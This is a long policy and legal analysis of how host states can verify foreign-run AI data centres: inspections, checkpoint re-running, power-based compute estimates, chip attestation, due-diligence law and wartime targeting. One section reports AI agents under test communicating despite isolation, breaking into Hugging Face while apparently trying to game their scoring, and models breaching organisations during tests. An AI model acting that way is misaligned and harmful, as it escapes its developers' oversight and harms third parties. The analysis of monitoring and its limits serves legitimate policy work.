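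Inspectors can also compare the operator's list of jobs with invoices, access logs and the number of accelerators each job would have needed. Wasil and colleagues warn that an operator may doctor the logs. Convincing forgeries are harder to produce when customers, banks and the electricity company hold their own records of some of the same activity.

Inspectors can also talk to the staff. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well for many purposes. Baker and colleagues are less sure, because the result depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Under the OPCW's rules, inspectors interview employees in the presence of the inspected state's representatives, which weakens the method. An engineer who needed a residence permit or a reference from her employer would be unlikely to report a violation in front of the employer's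 lawyer. A treaty for AI sites should therefore allow private interviews.

### Checking the workload

The most direct way to check a training run is to repeat part of it. During training, the operator regularly saves copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints. It would send the inspectors a digital fingerprint of each checkpoint as soon as it was saved, so that they could detect any later change to the file. The inspectors would then choose a random stretch between two checkpoints and load the earlier checkpoint onto a separate set of computers. They would run the declared code on the declared data and compare the result with the later checkpoint. A close match is good evidence that the operator trained the model as declared.

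Both sides would have to trust those computers completely, because the operator's weights, code and data would all pass through them. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". Baker and colleagues add that researchers still need tests for code and data designed to fool the comparison.

Even a perfect match covers only the jobs the operator declared, so inspectors must also account for the remaining accelerator-hours. Baker and colleagues propose using sensors for this, such as power meters, which would give an independent estimate of how much computing the site did.

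They also propose attaching network taps to the cables between accelerators. The taps would copy the traffic and check whether it fits the declared job. Engineers could fit some versions to existing machines, but the strongest ones need redesigned hardware near the chip. Scher and Thiergart describe a related device, a secure processor beside each accelerator in a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. In November 2024 they estimated that a simple version that confirms a chip's location would take one to two years to develop, and that making it and fitting it to existing chips would take about another year.

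A limit on network speed may be the most practical option for a host. Training a large model requires thousands of accelerators to exchange huge amounts of data, while answering written questions requires very little. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a group of 128 accelerators has fast internal connections and a very slow connection to everything else, so it can answer users' requests but can't efficiently take part in a large training run. Inspectors could check the limit by looking at cables and switches, without access to anyone's code. Scher and Thiergart think the limit needs only minor changes to existing technology.

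This would suit a site that the host has licensed only to answer requests. It would not help at a campus like Stargate UAE if the two governments wanted training there, and it would not reveal what customers used the answers for.

Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every technical obstacle they identified, but they think a determined state could probably get round the chip-based and device-based methods until engineers have built them and tried to break them. Their working paper draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews and has not been formally peer reviewed, so it is better evidence of what engineers should try than of what will succeed. A host signing a contract today can rely on inspectors to check the hardware and the records. For the workload, it would be wiser to require the adoption of new methods once an agreed body has tested them than to promise checks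 that don't yet exist.

### Would inspectors leak model weights?

The operator's main objection is that inspectors could steal its models or help someone else steal them. A model's weights may fit on a pocket-sized drive, and a copy would be worth far more than anything an inspector could carry out of a missile base. The inspectors might also work for a rival government. Their legal protection makes the risk more serious, because inspectors under both the INF agreement and the Chemical Weapons Convention are inviolable in the way diplomats are. The host could not arrest an inspector suspected of theft, and could prosecute only if whoever had sent the inspector waived the immunity.

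The usual reply is that inspectors rarely need access to the weights. They can read a serial number, examine a seal or count racks with every screen in the room off. Wasil and colleagues argue that limited access could be enough to establish that no forbidden training run is under way without revealing exactly what the machines are doing. Inspectors who bring no storage devices and never log in to a server are probably less of a threat than the technicians who work there every day.

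That reply is much weaker for workload checks, because re-running a job means handing over the model. Supporters answer that the separate computers could report only whether the results match, so inspectors would never see the weights, much as the OPCW can restrict an analysis to checking whether a listed chemical is present. This would protect the model if the computers were secure, but no operator should have to assume that they are. Baker and colleagues themselves accept that verification without adequate limits could compromise sensitive information and concentrate power. They want both sides to vet the taps and sensors extensively, and they limit their proposals to activities that use thousands of chips for several months.

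For now, the objection seems to justify leaving re-running out of an inspection agreement, but not to justify refusing a count. An operator worried about immunity could ask for the right to reject individual inspectors and search their bags, and for compensation from the inspectorate if a leak came from the team.

### Could the operator prepare for a visit?

An operator that learns of an inspection in advance can hide violations. The INF agreement allowed nine hours between the Soviet Union's choice of site and the team's arrival, and the flight plan gave the Americans some warning before that. The notice mattered little because a missile base is hard to hide in that time. A data centre operator, however, could use nine hours to bring back 50 missing servers by lorry from a warehouse in the same city, though not from another continent. A host that mainly fears smuggling abroad can therefore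 accept longer notice than one that fears a second, secret data hall nearby.

Shorter notice is one remedy, and the two hours' notice given at enrichment plants shows that operators of sensitive sites can tolerate it. Wasil and colleagues suggest stationing inspectors permanently at some facilities, as the US-Soviet arms treaty START I did. Resident inspectors would not need to give notice. But the operator would see them as a permanent risk to its secrets, and over time they might become friendly with the people they were supposed to check.

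Neither remedy would catch an operator that stops a forbidden job as the inspectors reach the gate. To catch it, inspectors would need evidence that the operator created earlier and can no longer change. If the operator files checkpoint fingerprints and job lists every day, it has to decide whether to lie before it knows when the next visit will be. Power meters under the inspectors' seal would keep recording between visits, so an operator that deleted a month of work an hour before an inspection would still have to explain the electricity used that month.

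## What can a host learn without entering the site?

An electricity meter at the grid connection records how much power a data centre uses. Water bills, customs papers, satellite images and signals from the chips can add to that record. A host can use these sources to estimate how large a site is and to notice when it grows, but it learns much less about what the machines are computing.

| Evidence | What it shows | Who holds it | What the host needs |
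|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Roughly how much computing the site can do | Electricity company | An energy law or a term in the grid connection |
| Cooling and water | Whether the heat fits the declared power | Water company, environmental agency | Water and discharge permits |
| Satellite and thermal images | Buildings, cooling units, heat | Commercial firms, governments | Money |
| Customs and construction records | Declared imports, planned capacity | Customs and planning offices | A duty to declare chip types and buyers |
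| Network traffic volume | How much data enters and leaves | Telecoms companies | A telecoms law or licence term |
| Staff reports | Possibly customers and purposes | Employees and contractors | Legal protection for people who report |
| Chip signals | Identity, firmware, rough location | Operator and chip supplier | A licence term that makes the operator share them |

### Electricity

A host can learn how much electricity a data centre uses from the electricity company, which meters the site to bill it. Officials don't need to enter the halls, because the meter can stand outside the protected area, and even a treaty like Estonia's agreement with Luxembourg would probably leave the host free to read it. Billing records are usually confidential, so the host needs a law that opens them to officials or a disclosure term in the site's connection agreement. Malaysia's planned disclosure law would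 cover electricity, but the government doesn't expect to put the bill before parliament until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026).

Wasil and colleagues think an accurate energy reading can give a reasonable estimate of a site's computing, though the estimate may be precise enough to catch only large violations. They point out that economists have similarly used energy consumption to question China's reported growth.

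#### From megawatts to operations

Suppose the meter shows an average of 100 megawatts over 30 days. Some of that power runs the cooling and other building equipment, so the host first divides by an overhead factor, *o*, the ratio of the site's total power to the power that reaches the computers. It then divides by *p*, the power each accelerator needs, including its share of the server and network around it. With *o* = 1.2 and *p* = 2 kilowatts, the number of accelerators is

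*N* = 100,000 kW / (1.2 × 2 kW) ≈ 41,700

The amount of computing also depends on the accelerator's top speed, *r*, the share of that speed it achieves in practice, *u*, and the time in seconds, *t*. If *r* is 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations (single steps of arithmetic) a second and *u* is 40%, then over 30 days

*C* = *N* × *r* × *u* × *t* = 41,700 × 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations

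An overhead factor of 1.2 suits an efficient new site. Google reports about 1.1 for its own data centres, while the industry average in the Uptime Institute's surveys is a little above 1.5. Nvidia lists a maximum power of 14.3 kilowatts for a server with eight Blackwell accelerators, or about 1.8 kilowatts per accelerator, and the network brings that to about 2. The accelerator speed is Nvidia's figure for 16-bit arithmetic on the Blackwell accelerators in its GB200 systems. Meta reported that its accelerators ran at 38% to 43% of their top speed when it trained its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, mostly because they spent time waiting for data or for other accelerators.

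| Assumption changed | Accelerators | Operations in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41,700 | 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Overhead factor of 1.5 | 33,300 | 8.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 2.5 kW per accelerator | 33,300 | 8.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 30% of top speed | 41,700 | 8.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 8-bit arithmetic, at twice the speed | 41,700 | 2.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| H100s, at 1.4 kW and 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second | 59,500 | 6.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

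If the overhead, the power per accelerator and the share of top speed are all at their less favourable values, the total falls to 5.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, about half the original estimate. Newer chips raise the total. Epoch AI projects that Stargate UAE will have the equivalent of two million H100s on 1,000 megawatts of computer power, which implies about 1.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations from the same meter reading. A host therefore needs to know which chips a site uses to make more than a rough estimate.

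Wasil and colleagues put the training of the most powerful models of 2024 at about 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Even on the low estimate of its capacity, the site could do roughly ten times that much computing in a month. Training runs have grown since. Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which would occupy the whole site for four to five months.

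A host cannot tell from the electricity meter whose model is running, what it is for, or whether the site is training a model or serving users. The roughly 36,000 Nvidia chips that Aolani Cloud plans to provide to ByteDance in Malaysia would draw about 86 megawatts on the same assumptions. The Malaysian authorities could hardly overlook a load of that size, but they would see the same reading if the tenant were a Malaysian bank.

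The way a site's power use varies over the day is a clue to whether it is training a model or serving users. A long training run tends to draw steady power for weeks, while users send more requests in the daytime. But a company with customers in many time zones also has a steady load, and an operator can fill quiet hours with other jobs. Scher and Thiergart expect workloads to be difficult to classify from power use when a capable state is trying to mislead the observer. Classification would be easier if the operator briefly let the observer see its code, because the observer could then learn the power patterns of known jobs.

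Small changes are also hard to detect from electricity use. If an operator removed 400 of the 41,700 accelerators, the reading would fall by about one megawatt, and hot weather could hide that drop by increasing the power needed for cooling. Inspectors who checked 300 accelerators on site would probably notice the removal. The US rule of November 2026 starts to apply at roughly 760 H100s, which need only about 1.3 megawatts, so a Chinese customer could pass that threshold without any visible change in a large site's electricity bill.

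### Heat, water and satellite images

Almost all the electricity that enters a data centre becomes heat, which the operator must remove. A 100-megawatt site that removed all this heat by evaporating water would need about 3.6 million litres a day. The water company meters the supply, and the environmental agency can demand figures as a condition of the site's permits.

Heat and water figures are most useful as a check on the electricity records. If a site gives off much more heat than its grid supply can explain, it may also be running on its own generators, and the host can then require a meter on those. Low water use is weak evidence of low electricity use, because many cooling systems recirculate water or use air.

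Heat also shows up in infrared images, which Wasil and colleagues say can reveal a large computing site even when its building looks ordinary. They also say commercial satellites can pick out objects less than a metre across, enough to identify specialised cooling units. Anyone can buy such images, so the host needs neither the operator's consent nor a power to enter. The IAEA regularly uses satellite images to assess what states tell it about their nuclear activities and to plan inspections. A host could likewise compare images of a new campus with the building plans and ask about a hall that isn't on them.

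Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods. That seems right for a site whose location the host already knows, since a photograph of the roof doesn't show how many racks are full. Images also go out of date, so a host that relies on them should order its own at regular intervals.

### Customs and construction records

Customs officers can count accelerators before they reach a site. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for imports that far exceed what a region's declared sites need. A host can make the same comparison for a single site. If customs papers show 60,000 accelerators going to a campus whose electricity use suggests that 41,700 are running, the others may be in storage, idle or in another country, and the host can ask the operator about them.

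Malaysia did not have the documents to make this comparison. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," Johari Abdul Ghani, the trade minister, told parliament on 1 December 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He had asked the United States, the supplier state, for a list of the importers. Less than two weeks earlier, his deputy had promised a review of AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*).

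One difficulty is that the machines may belong to a tenant, as Speedmatrix's did. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told The Straits Times that companies renting out data centre space may know little about who ultimately uses the computing, and that most operators have confidentiality agreements with their clients. A disclosure law would have to override those agreements and bind the tenant as well as the landlord.

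Malaysia's planned requirement to declare imports covers only chips under US export controls. The trade ministry would therefore not count Chinese-made accelerators or American chips below the control threshold, even though both use Malaysian power. If the purpose is to know which accelerators are in Malaysia, the requirement should cover all those above a certain speed, whoever made them. The register would be manageable, since the minister counted 117 data centres in the country, at least 55 of them operating, according to Lowyat.NET's *Govt Urges Transparency From NVIDIA Regarding Its Corporate Partners*.

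A host can learn a site's maximum capacity from construction records, such as a planning application, a fire plan or an order for transformers, often years before any chips arrive. It usually has these documents already. They show only what the operator could install, so officials still need meter readings or customs papers to find out what it actually installed.

### Network traffic

The telecoms companies that connect a data centre can measure how much data passes through its cables. A host can make reporting this volume a condition of their licences. Reading the content normally requires a court order, and encryption usually prevents it even then.

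Under a treaty like Estonia's, the host may not censor or restrict a site's communications. Counting the volume of traffic does not censor or restrict them, but the home state might still object that the figures reveal something about official business. A treaty for an AI site should therefore expressly allow the count.

A host could learn less than it might expect from the amount of data entering and leaving the site. A written answer of 500 words takes up about three kilobytes, so a million answers come to about three gigabytes, roughly the size of one film. A site could therefore serve a whole country with text and produce little traffic. The heavy traffic of a training run stays mostly on cables inside the building. A finished model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, is small by comparison and would cross a 100-gigabit-per-second connection in 80 seconds. Heavy traffic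 into or out of the site might mean that it produces video, receives training data or makes backups, and the host would have to ask the operator which.

### Staff reports

An employee can tell the host things that meters don't record, such as a customer's name or the purpose of a job. The host needs a law that protects people who report and overrides any confidentiality clause that would stop them from talking to the authorities.

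The United States is considering a programme of this kind for chip smuggling. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in May 2026 and sent to the House of Representatives, would pay people 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their information, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Credible reports would have to lead to an investigation within 60 days. The bill follows a model that has produced large payments in finance. Wasil and colleagues cite three people whose information about the American broker Merrill Lynch led to a $415 million settlement and $83 million in awards.

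The American programme would collect its reports for BIS. A technician in Johor who saw servers leave at night might have a financial reason to tell the US government but not the Malaysian government. A host could offer its own reward, or ask BIS to pass on reports about sites in the host's territory. The host should treat a single report as a lead to check against customs papers and electricity records, because a dismissed employee or a competitor may have reasons to invent one.

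### Signals from the chips

A chip can help show where it is by answering a message quickly. In a location check, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its built-in secret key and sends it back. The server checks the signature and measures how long the answer took.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip's distance from the server, in kilometres, can be no more than

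*d* = 200 × *t* / 2

A chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds must be within 400 kilometres of it, which rules out China. Network congestion can make a chip seem further away than it is, but never nearer. Using servers in several places can narrow the area, though not to a particular building. A check from Singapore would struggle to distinguish a chip in Johor from one in Singapore, which matters to Malaysia because its permit rule applies when a chip crosses that border.

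Scher and Thiergart see the private key as the weak point, because anyone who extracted it could send responses from somewhere else that appear to come from the chip. They expect that chips will need better tamper protection before a government can rely on these checks.

Attestation can cover a chip's identity and its firmware, the basic software built into it. Nvidia describes how its Fleet Intelligence system does this. The operator installs a small program on each server, which collects measurements that the chip signs with a key Nvidia has certified. The signed measurements go to an Nvidia service, which compares them with the values Nvidia expects and returns a pass or a fail. The system repeats the check daily or on demand.

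#### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia first presented this software as an optional tool for monitoring the health of a company's machines. It had then shown the location feature only in private and had not confirmed the feature's existence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the software at all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States. Nvidia says the software already covers more than 100,000 accelerators and lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits.

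That is about as many accelerators as two and a half 100-megawatt sites would hold. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that the number does not show how well the system detects diversion, and that Nvidia gave neither a start date for the requirement nor its exact method of checking location. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software uses response times and data from the servers. Nvidia's technical description explains attestation in detail but not the location check, so the claim about response times needs confirmation.

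Fleet Intelligence can monitor H100s but supports attestation only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The requirement as announced leaves out American cloud companies, which operate much of the foreign-run computing in host states.

Neoclouds will probably adopt Nvidia's fleet intelligence software, because they want more chips. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American supplier with a hub in Malaysia, said his company would adopt it if that helped customers get approval (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Nvidia will also continue to visit customers' sites after delivery.

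#### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress may soon require some form of chip tracking. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Eastland reported on 4 December, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed had agreed the day before to attach the Act to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century, but at that point it had not yet voted on this one, so the Act was not law.

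The committee's text would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. As far as practicable, the mechanism must make it possible to verify whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. It could be a location signal or a periodic on-site audit. Rehman, who notes that she has no legal training, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so an operator could prepare for them. The objection is sound, although the department could require short notice in its own rules.

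The industry has argued over whether location signals are feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said in an interview that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him tracking was feasible for the company (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. But less than three weeks later Nvidia made its own location software compulsory for many customers, which makes his account more believable.

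#### Can a host rely on the supplier's report?

Under Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia vouches for the keys, sets the expected values and runs the service that compares them. The operator sees the results and can show them to BIS, but the host state has no role.

A host could do some of the checking itself. It could run its own servers for the location check and choose the random numbers, so that nobody could reuse an old answer. It could also verify the chips' signatures, which requires only Nvidia's public certificates. But it would still have to trust that Nvidia had certified only genuine chips and that nobody had kept copies of the chips' secret keys. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of checks built into chips. Researchers also still need a reliable way to confirm that a finished chip matches its published design.

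Whether that trust is reasonable depends on whom the host suspects. If Malaysia fears that a tenant is smuggling chips to China, Nvidia's report would be useful, because the US government also wants to know and Nvidia risks penalties if it hides evidence. Nvidia does, however, have a commercial interest in finding few problems. If Malaysia suspected an American operator of breaking Malaysian rules with Washington's approval, a report from another American company would be much weaker evidence. A location report would not identify the customer or describe the workload in either case.

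The easiest step for a host is to ask for reports that already exist. Fleet Intelligence lets operators download an inventory of their accelerators, with the result of each integrity check. Malaysia could require every neocloud, as a condition of the company's licence, to send it that file each month. The government would then have part of the list that its minister had to request from Washington.

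## Is the host responsible for a site it cannot inspect?

If someone uses a closed data centre to break into computers in another country, the victim's government may blame the host as well as the intruder. The host will probably answer that it did not know and had no right to inspect the site. The two International Court of Justice (ICJ) judgments most relevant to this defence concerned sea mines and a pulp mill, and governments disagree about how far either judgment applies to computers.

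### Mines in the Corfu Channel

On 22 October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, in the strait between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu. The explosions killed 44 people and injured 42. Britain suspected that two Yugoslav ships had laid the mines with Albania's agreement, but could not prove it. In *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), the court did not establish who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania had known about them and had not warned the ships.

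The court relied on every state's duty "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate other states' rights. It held that a state's control of its territory does not necessarily mean it knows what happens there, and does not by itself oblige the state to prove its innocence. But when another state asks for an explanation, it cannot simply reply that it did not know, and may have to explain what it did to find out.

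Control does affect what counts as proof. Because a victim usually can't collect evidence in another state's territory, the court allowed Britain to rely on indirect evidence, provided that the evidence left no reasonable doubt. The court also held that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping the strait for mines without permission.

The court had plenty of such evidence. Albania kept a close watch on the strait and had fired towards British cruisers that May. The minelayers would have needed at least two hours and passed about 500 metres from the coast. The court's experts sent a blacked-out boat past a lookout post on a moonless night, and observers there saw and heard it. After the explosions, Albania protested about the British minesweepers but not about the mines, and it opened no inquiry. Its lookouts had reported the British ships almost two hours before the first explosion,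 which left enough time to warn the ships.

### A pulp mill on the River Uruguay

The other case is closer to a foreign-operated data centre. Uruguay had allowed Botnia, a Finnish company, to build a pulp mill on a river that Uruguay shares with Argentina. Argentina feared pollution and sued Uruguay, the host, rather than Finland.

The International Court of Justice (2010) held that a state must use "all the means at its disposal" to prevent activities on its territory from causing significant environmental damage in another state. This duty of due diligence requires reasonable care but does not make the state guarantee that no harm will occur. Under the river treaty in that case, reasonable care included making rules, enforcing them with some vigilance and monitoring private operators.

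The court also found that general international law requires an assessment of an industrial project that may do significant harm across a border. The state must ensure this is done before the project goes ahead, and monitoring must continue for as long as the plant operates. Each state can decide what the assessment contains.

Uruguay breached its procedural duties when it authorised the mill without first informing the joint river commission. It could not rely on what the companies had told the commission. But Argentina did not prove that Uruguay had failed to take reasonable care over pollution. According to the court's press release, *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), the court awarded no compensation and refused to order Uruguay to dismantle the mill, but Uruguay had to keep monitoring the mill.

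### Do these duties apply to computers?

In 2015, a group of government experts at the United Nations agreed on a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts committed with computers and networks. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, reports that states still disagree about whether this is also a legal obligation. If it is only voluntary, a victim can complain about the host's inaction but cannot claim compensation for it.

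The Cyber Law Toolkit's *Due diligence*, an online guide for lawyers, lists Israel, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and Canada among the states that treat due diligence in cyberspace as voluntary. Israel argued in 2020 that due diligence seems useful in fields such as environmental law, but had served only as the basis for a voluntary norm in cyberspace. On this view, duties of care come from specific rules that states have accepted, and they have not accepted one for computer networks.

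Estonia, France, Germany, Japan and Switzerland are among the states that regard the duty as binding. The guide also treats it as binding. Coco and de Souza Dias (2021) argue that states must use their best efforts to prevent, stop and redress cyber harm that they know about or can foresee. Estonia wants hosts to answer for cyber harm from their territory, yet it bars Luxembourg, which hosts its data embassy, from examining the servers there.

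The view that the duty is binding seems stronger where the host knows an attack is under way. In the Corfu Channel case, the court chose to rely on general principles instead of the 1907 treaty on mines, which applied only in wartime, and nothing in those principles limits them to ships. The duties of prior assessment and continuous monitoring from the pulp mill case are harder to apply, because the court based them on environmental law and hacking a database is not a form of pollution.

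### How AI agents under test can cause harm abroad

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision. METR, which evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scoring them.

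The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Anthropic, another American AI company, disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, some dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). If the operator needs days or months to notice an intrusion, a host that can monitor only the site's electricity use is unlikely to notice it sooner.

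Only the state where the servers stood would have a host's duties, and the companies' nationality doesn't show which state that was. Suppose a foreign company's agents in Johor got into the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Malaysia might know nothing until Australia complained. If Australia sent the times of the intrusion and the internet addresses it came from, Malaysia would have enough information to act. It could order the company to stop the agents and preserve its logs, and then tell Australia what it had found. If Malaysia did nothing, it could be responsible for the harm that followed the complaint, though probably not for the original intrusion.

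Malaysia might object that the UN norm concerns internationally wrongful acts, which normally only states commit, and that a company ran the botched test. Australia could reply that the duty in the Corfu Channel case covers acts contrary to other states' rights, and that the court applied it without knowing who had laid the mines. Australia might still have no court to hear its argument, because the ICJ can hear a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction.

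### Can the host plead ignorance after signing away inspection?

A host that had accepted an agreement like Estonia's could argue that the ICJ found Albania responsible for what its lookouts must have seen, whereas the host has nobody watching inside the server hall. Its duty is to use the means at its disposal, and these no longer include the right of entry it gave up. If its police forced their way in, the host would break its treaty with the home state. International law also accepts that some buildings are closed to the host, since an embassy stays inviolable even when its occupants misuse it.

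The victim state can reply that the host chose not to know what happens at the site. Nearly every state has accepted that embassies are closed to the host, but the victim never agreed to the data centre treaty. Under general treaty law, two states cannot take away a third state's rights without its consent. If they could, a host could escape its duty of care towards every other state by signing an agreement with one foreign government. The pulp mill judgment also supports looking at the host's conduct before the site opened, when it could still have insisted on reports or outside inspectors.

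Much of the disagreement is about the word "knowingly", which on a strict reading covers only a host that actually knew of the harmful use, and on a broader reading also covers one that should have known. In the Corfu Channel judgment, the court declined to conclude from control alone that a state "knew, or ought to have known" of an unlawful act, but it left open whether "ought to have known" would be enough with other evidence.

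The host's plea of ignorance therefore seems fairly strong for a first, unexpected attack. It is weaker if the host signed without assessing an obvious risk, and it largely fails after a credible warning. The host then knows about the attack and must use its remaining powers, such as questioning the operator, complaining to the home state or invoking an emergency clause. A contract can make the operator pay the host's losses, but it does not release the host from its duties to other states.

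Bahrain would find it harder than Luxembourg to argue that it could not inspect the site, because Bahraini officials may still enter the building. A court could reasonably ask why they had not done so or requested the provider's customer records.

### When the home state is responsible

The host state is responsible for its own failure to prevent or stop the harm. Whether the home state is responsible for the attack itself depends on the rules of attribution, under which certain conduct counts as a state's own. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out these rules in its *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001).

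| Who carried out the attack | Is the home state responsible for it? | What the victim must show |
|---|---|---|
| A state organ, such as an intelligence agency | Yes, even if officials exceeded their orders | That the agency did it |
| A company acting for the state | Yes | That the state gave instructions, or directed or controlled the operation |
| An independent company | No, unless the state adopts the act as its own | The state's adoption of the act, or a separate failure of care |

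The middle row is usually the hardest to prove. In *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), the ICJ found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels, but did not attribute their abuses to it because there was no proof that Washington had effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place. By that standard, a government does not become responsible for a cloud company's hacking just by owning shares in the company, subsidising it or licensing its chips. But if it orders the company to copy a foreign ministry's files, the copying counts as the government's own act.

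A state is responsible for an intelligence officer who exceeds his orders, but this rule is hard to apply to AI agents that exceed their instructions, because software is not an officer. If a government laboratory's agents escaped from a test, the victim would probably base its claim on the officials' decision to run the test without adequate safeguards. No international court has decided such a case.

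An independent company's home state may still have its own duty of care. Under the pulp mill judgment, a state's duty to prevent environmental damage applies beyond its territory, in "any area under its jurisdiction". A treaty that shuts out the host and leaves the home state in charge of the site strengthens the argument that the home state must supervise the site. The argument is weaker if the home state's only link with the site is that the operator's parent company is registered in that state.

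### When a data centre becomes a lawful target

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, which responded with drones and missiles against the Gulf states. Human Rights Watch's *Iran Unlawful Strikes Across Gulf Endanger Civilians* (2026) records strikes in six of them. On 1 March Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. A third, in Bahrain, was damaged. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) lists it among the centres hit by drones or missiles, while RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* attributes the damage to debris from a nearby strike.

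The attacks interrupted banking and payments. AWS divides each region into separate "availability zones" so that one can take over if another fails. Abuwasel (2026) reports in *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* that the strikes badly damaged two of the three zones in the Emirates at once, as well as one in Bahrain. SMEX, a Lebanese digital rights group, says later attacks did further damage in Bahrain. It also cites reports of American and Israeli strikes on two or more data centres in Tehran, one of which was said to have ties to the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

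The law of armed conflict forbids attacks on civilian objects. A building loses that protection if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or disabling it would bring a definite military advantage. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* applies this test to what a particular data centre does, so AWS's sale of cloud services to the US Defense Department does not make every AWS building a target. A centre that runs military AI or processes intelligence during the war can become one, but having trained a model before the war is not enough if the centre no longer works for the military.

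Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility for the attacks and linked the centres to American military and intelligence networks. Iranian state television said the purpose was "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy. An attacker must determine that role before it attacks, and if in doubt it must treat the building as civilian.

Nobody has published evidence that any military was using the three centres. The United States normally requires its defence contractors to store military data on American soil or at its bases, though officials can allow exceptions. In Euronews' *Data centres are the new target in modern warfare during Iran war* (2026), the expert Boulanin considers it "very likely" that the infrastructure was purely civilian and the attack therefore unlawful. Just Security is more cautious because too many facts remain secret, but Boulanin's view seems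 more likely given the public evidence.

Many data centres serve civilian and military customers from the same halls. If the military use meets the test, the whole building generally becomes a lawful target, but the attacker must still weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage. The United States and Israel would not count damage to civilian servers inside such a building, while the International Committee of the Red Cross would. All three would count foreseeable deaths from a hospital losing its records, but not the inconvenience of a failed banking app.

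Backups in other countries reduce the advantage of destroying the building but do not restore its protection. Civilian harm can be hard to predict because an attacker seldom knows which services run in a particular building. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) cites a 2021 fire at one French data centre that took more than 3.6 million web pages offline.

States at war must also take feasible precautions to protect civilians under their control, such as keeping military and civilian data in separate buildings. South Korea has a dedicated defence data centre, and Just Security reports that North Korean attacks on it in 2017 did not affect civilian data. A host can hardly take this precaution at a foreign-operated site if it does not know whether an army is among the customers.

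### What serving an army does to a neutral host

A state that stays out of a war still has duties, which come from the Hague Conventions of 1907. Lottaz, in *Gulf Limbo*, groups them into abstaining from the hostilities, preventing either side from using neutral territory for military purposes, and treating both sides alike. The Gulf states have not joined these conventions, but Kudrin (2026), in *The U.S.-Iran War*, notes that many scholars regard the rules as binding on all states.

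The 1907 rules for communications are the closest thing to a rule for data centres. Article 3 of Hague Convention V forbids a state at war to use a military radio station on neutral soil, even one built in peacetime, if the station is not open to public messages. Article 8, however, does not require the neutral state to stop either side from using telegraph or telephone cables, including private ones. A closed data hall that serves only one army resembles the radio station, while a public cloud that carries an army's email is more like the cables.

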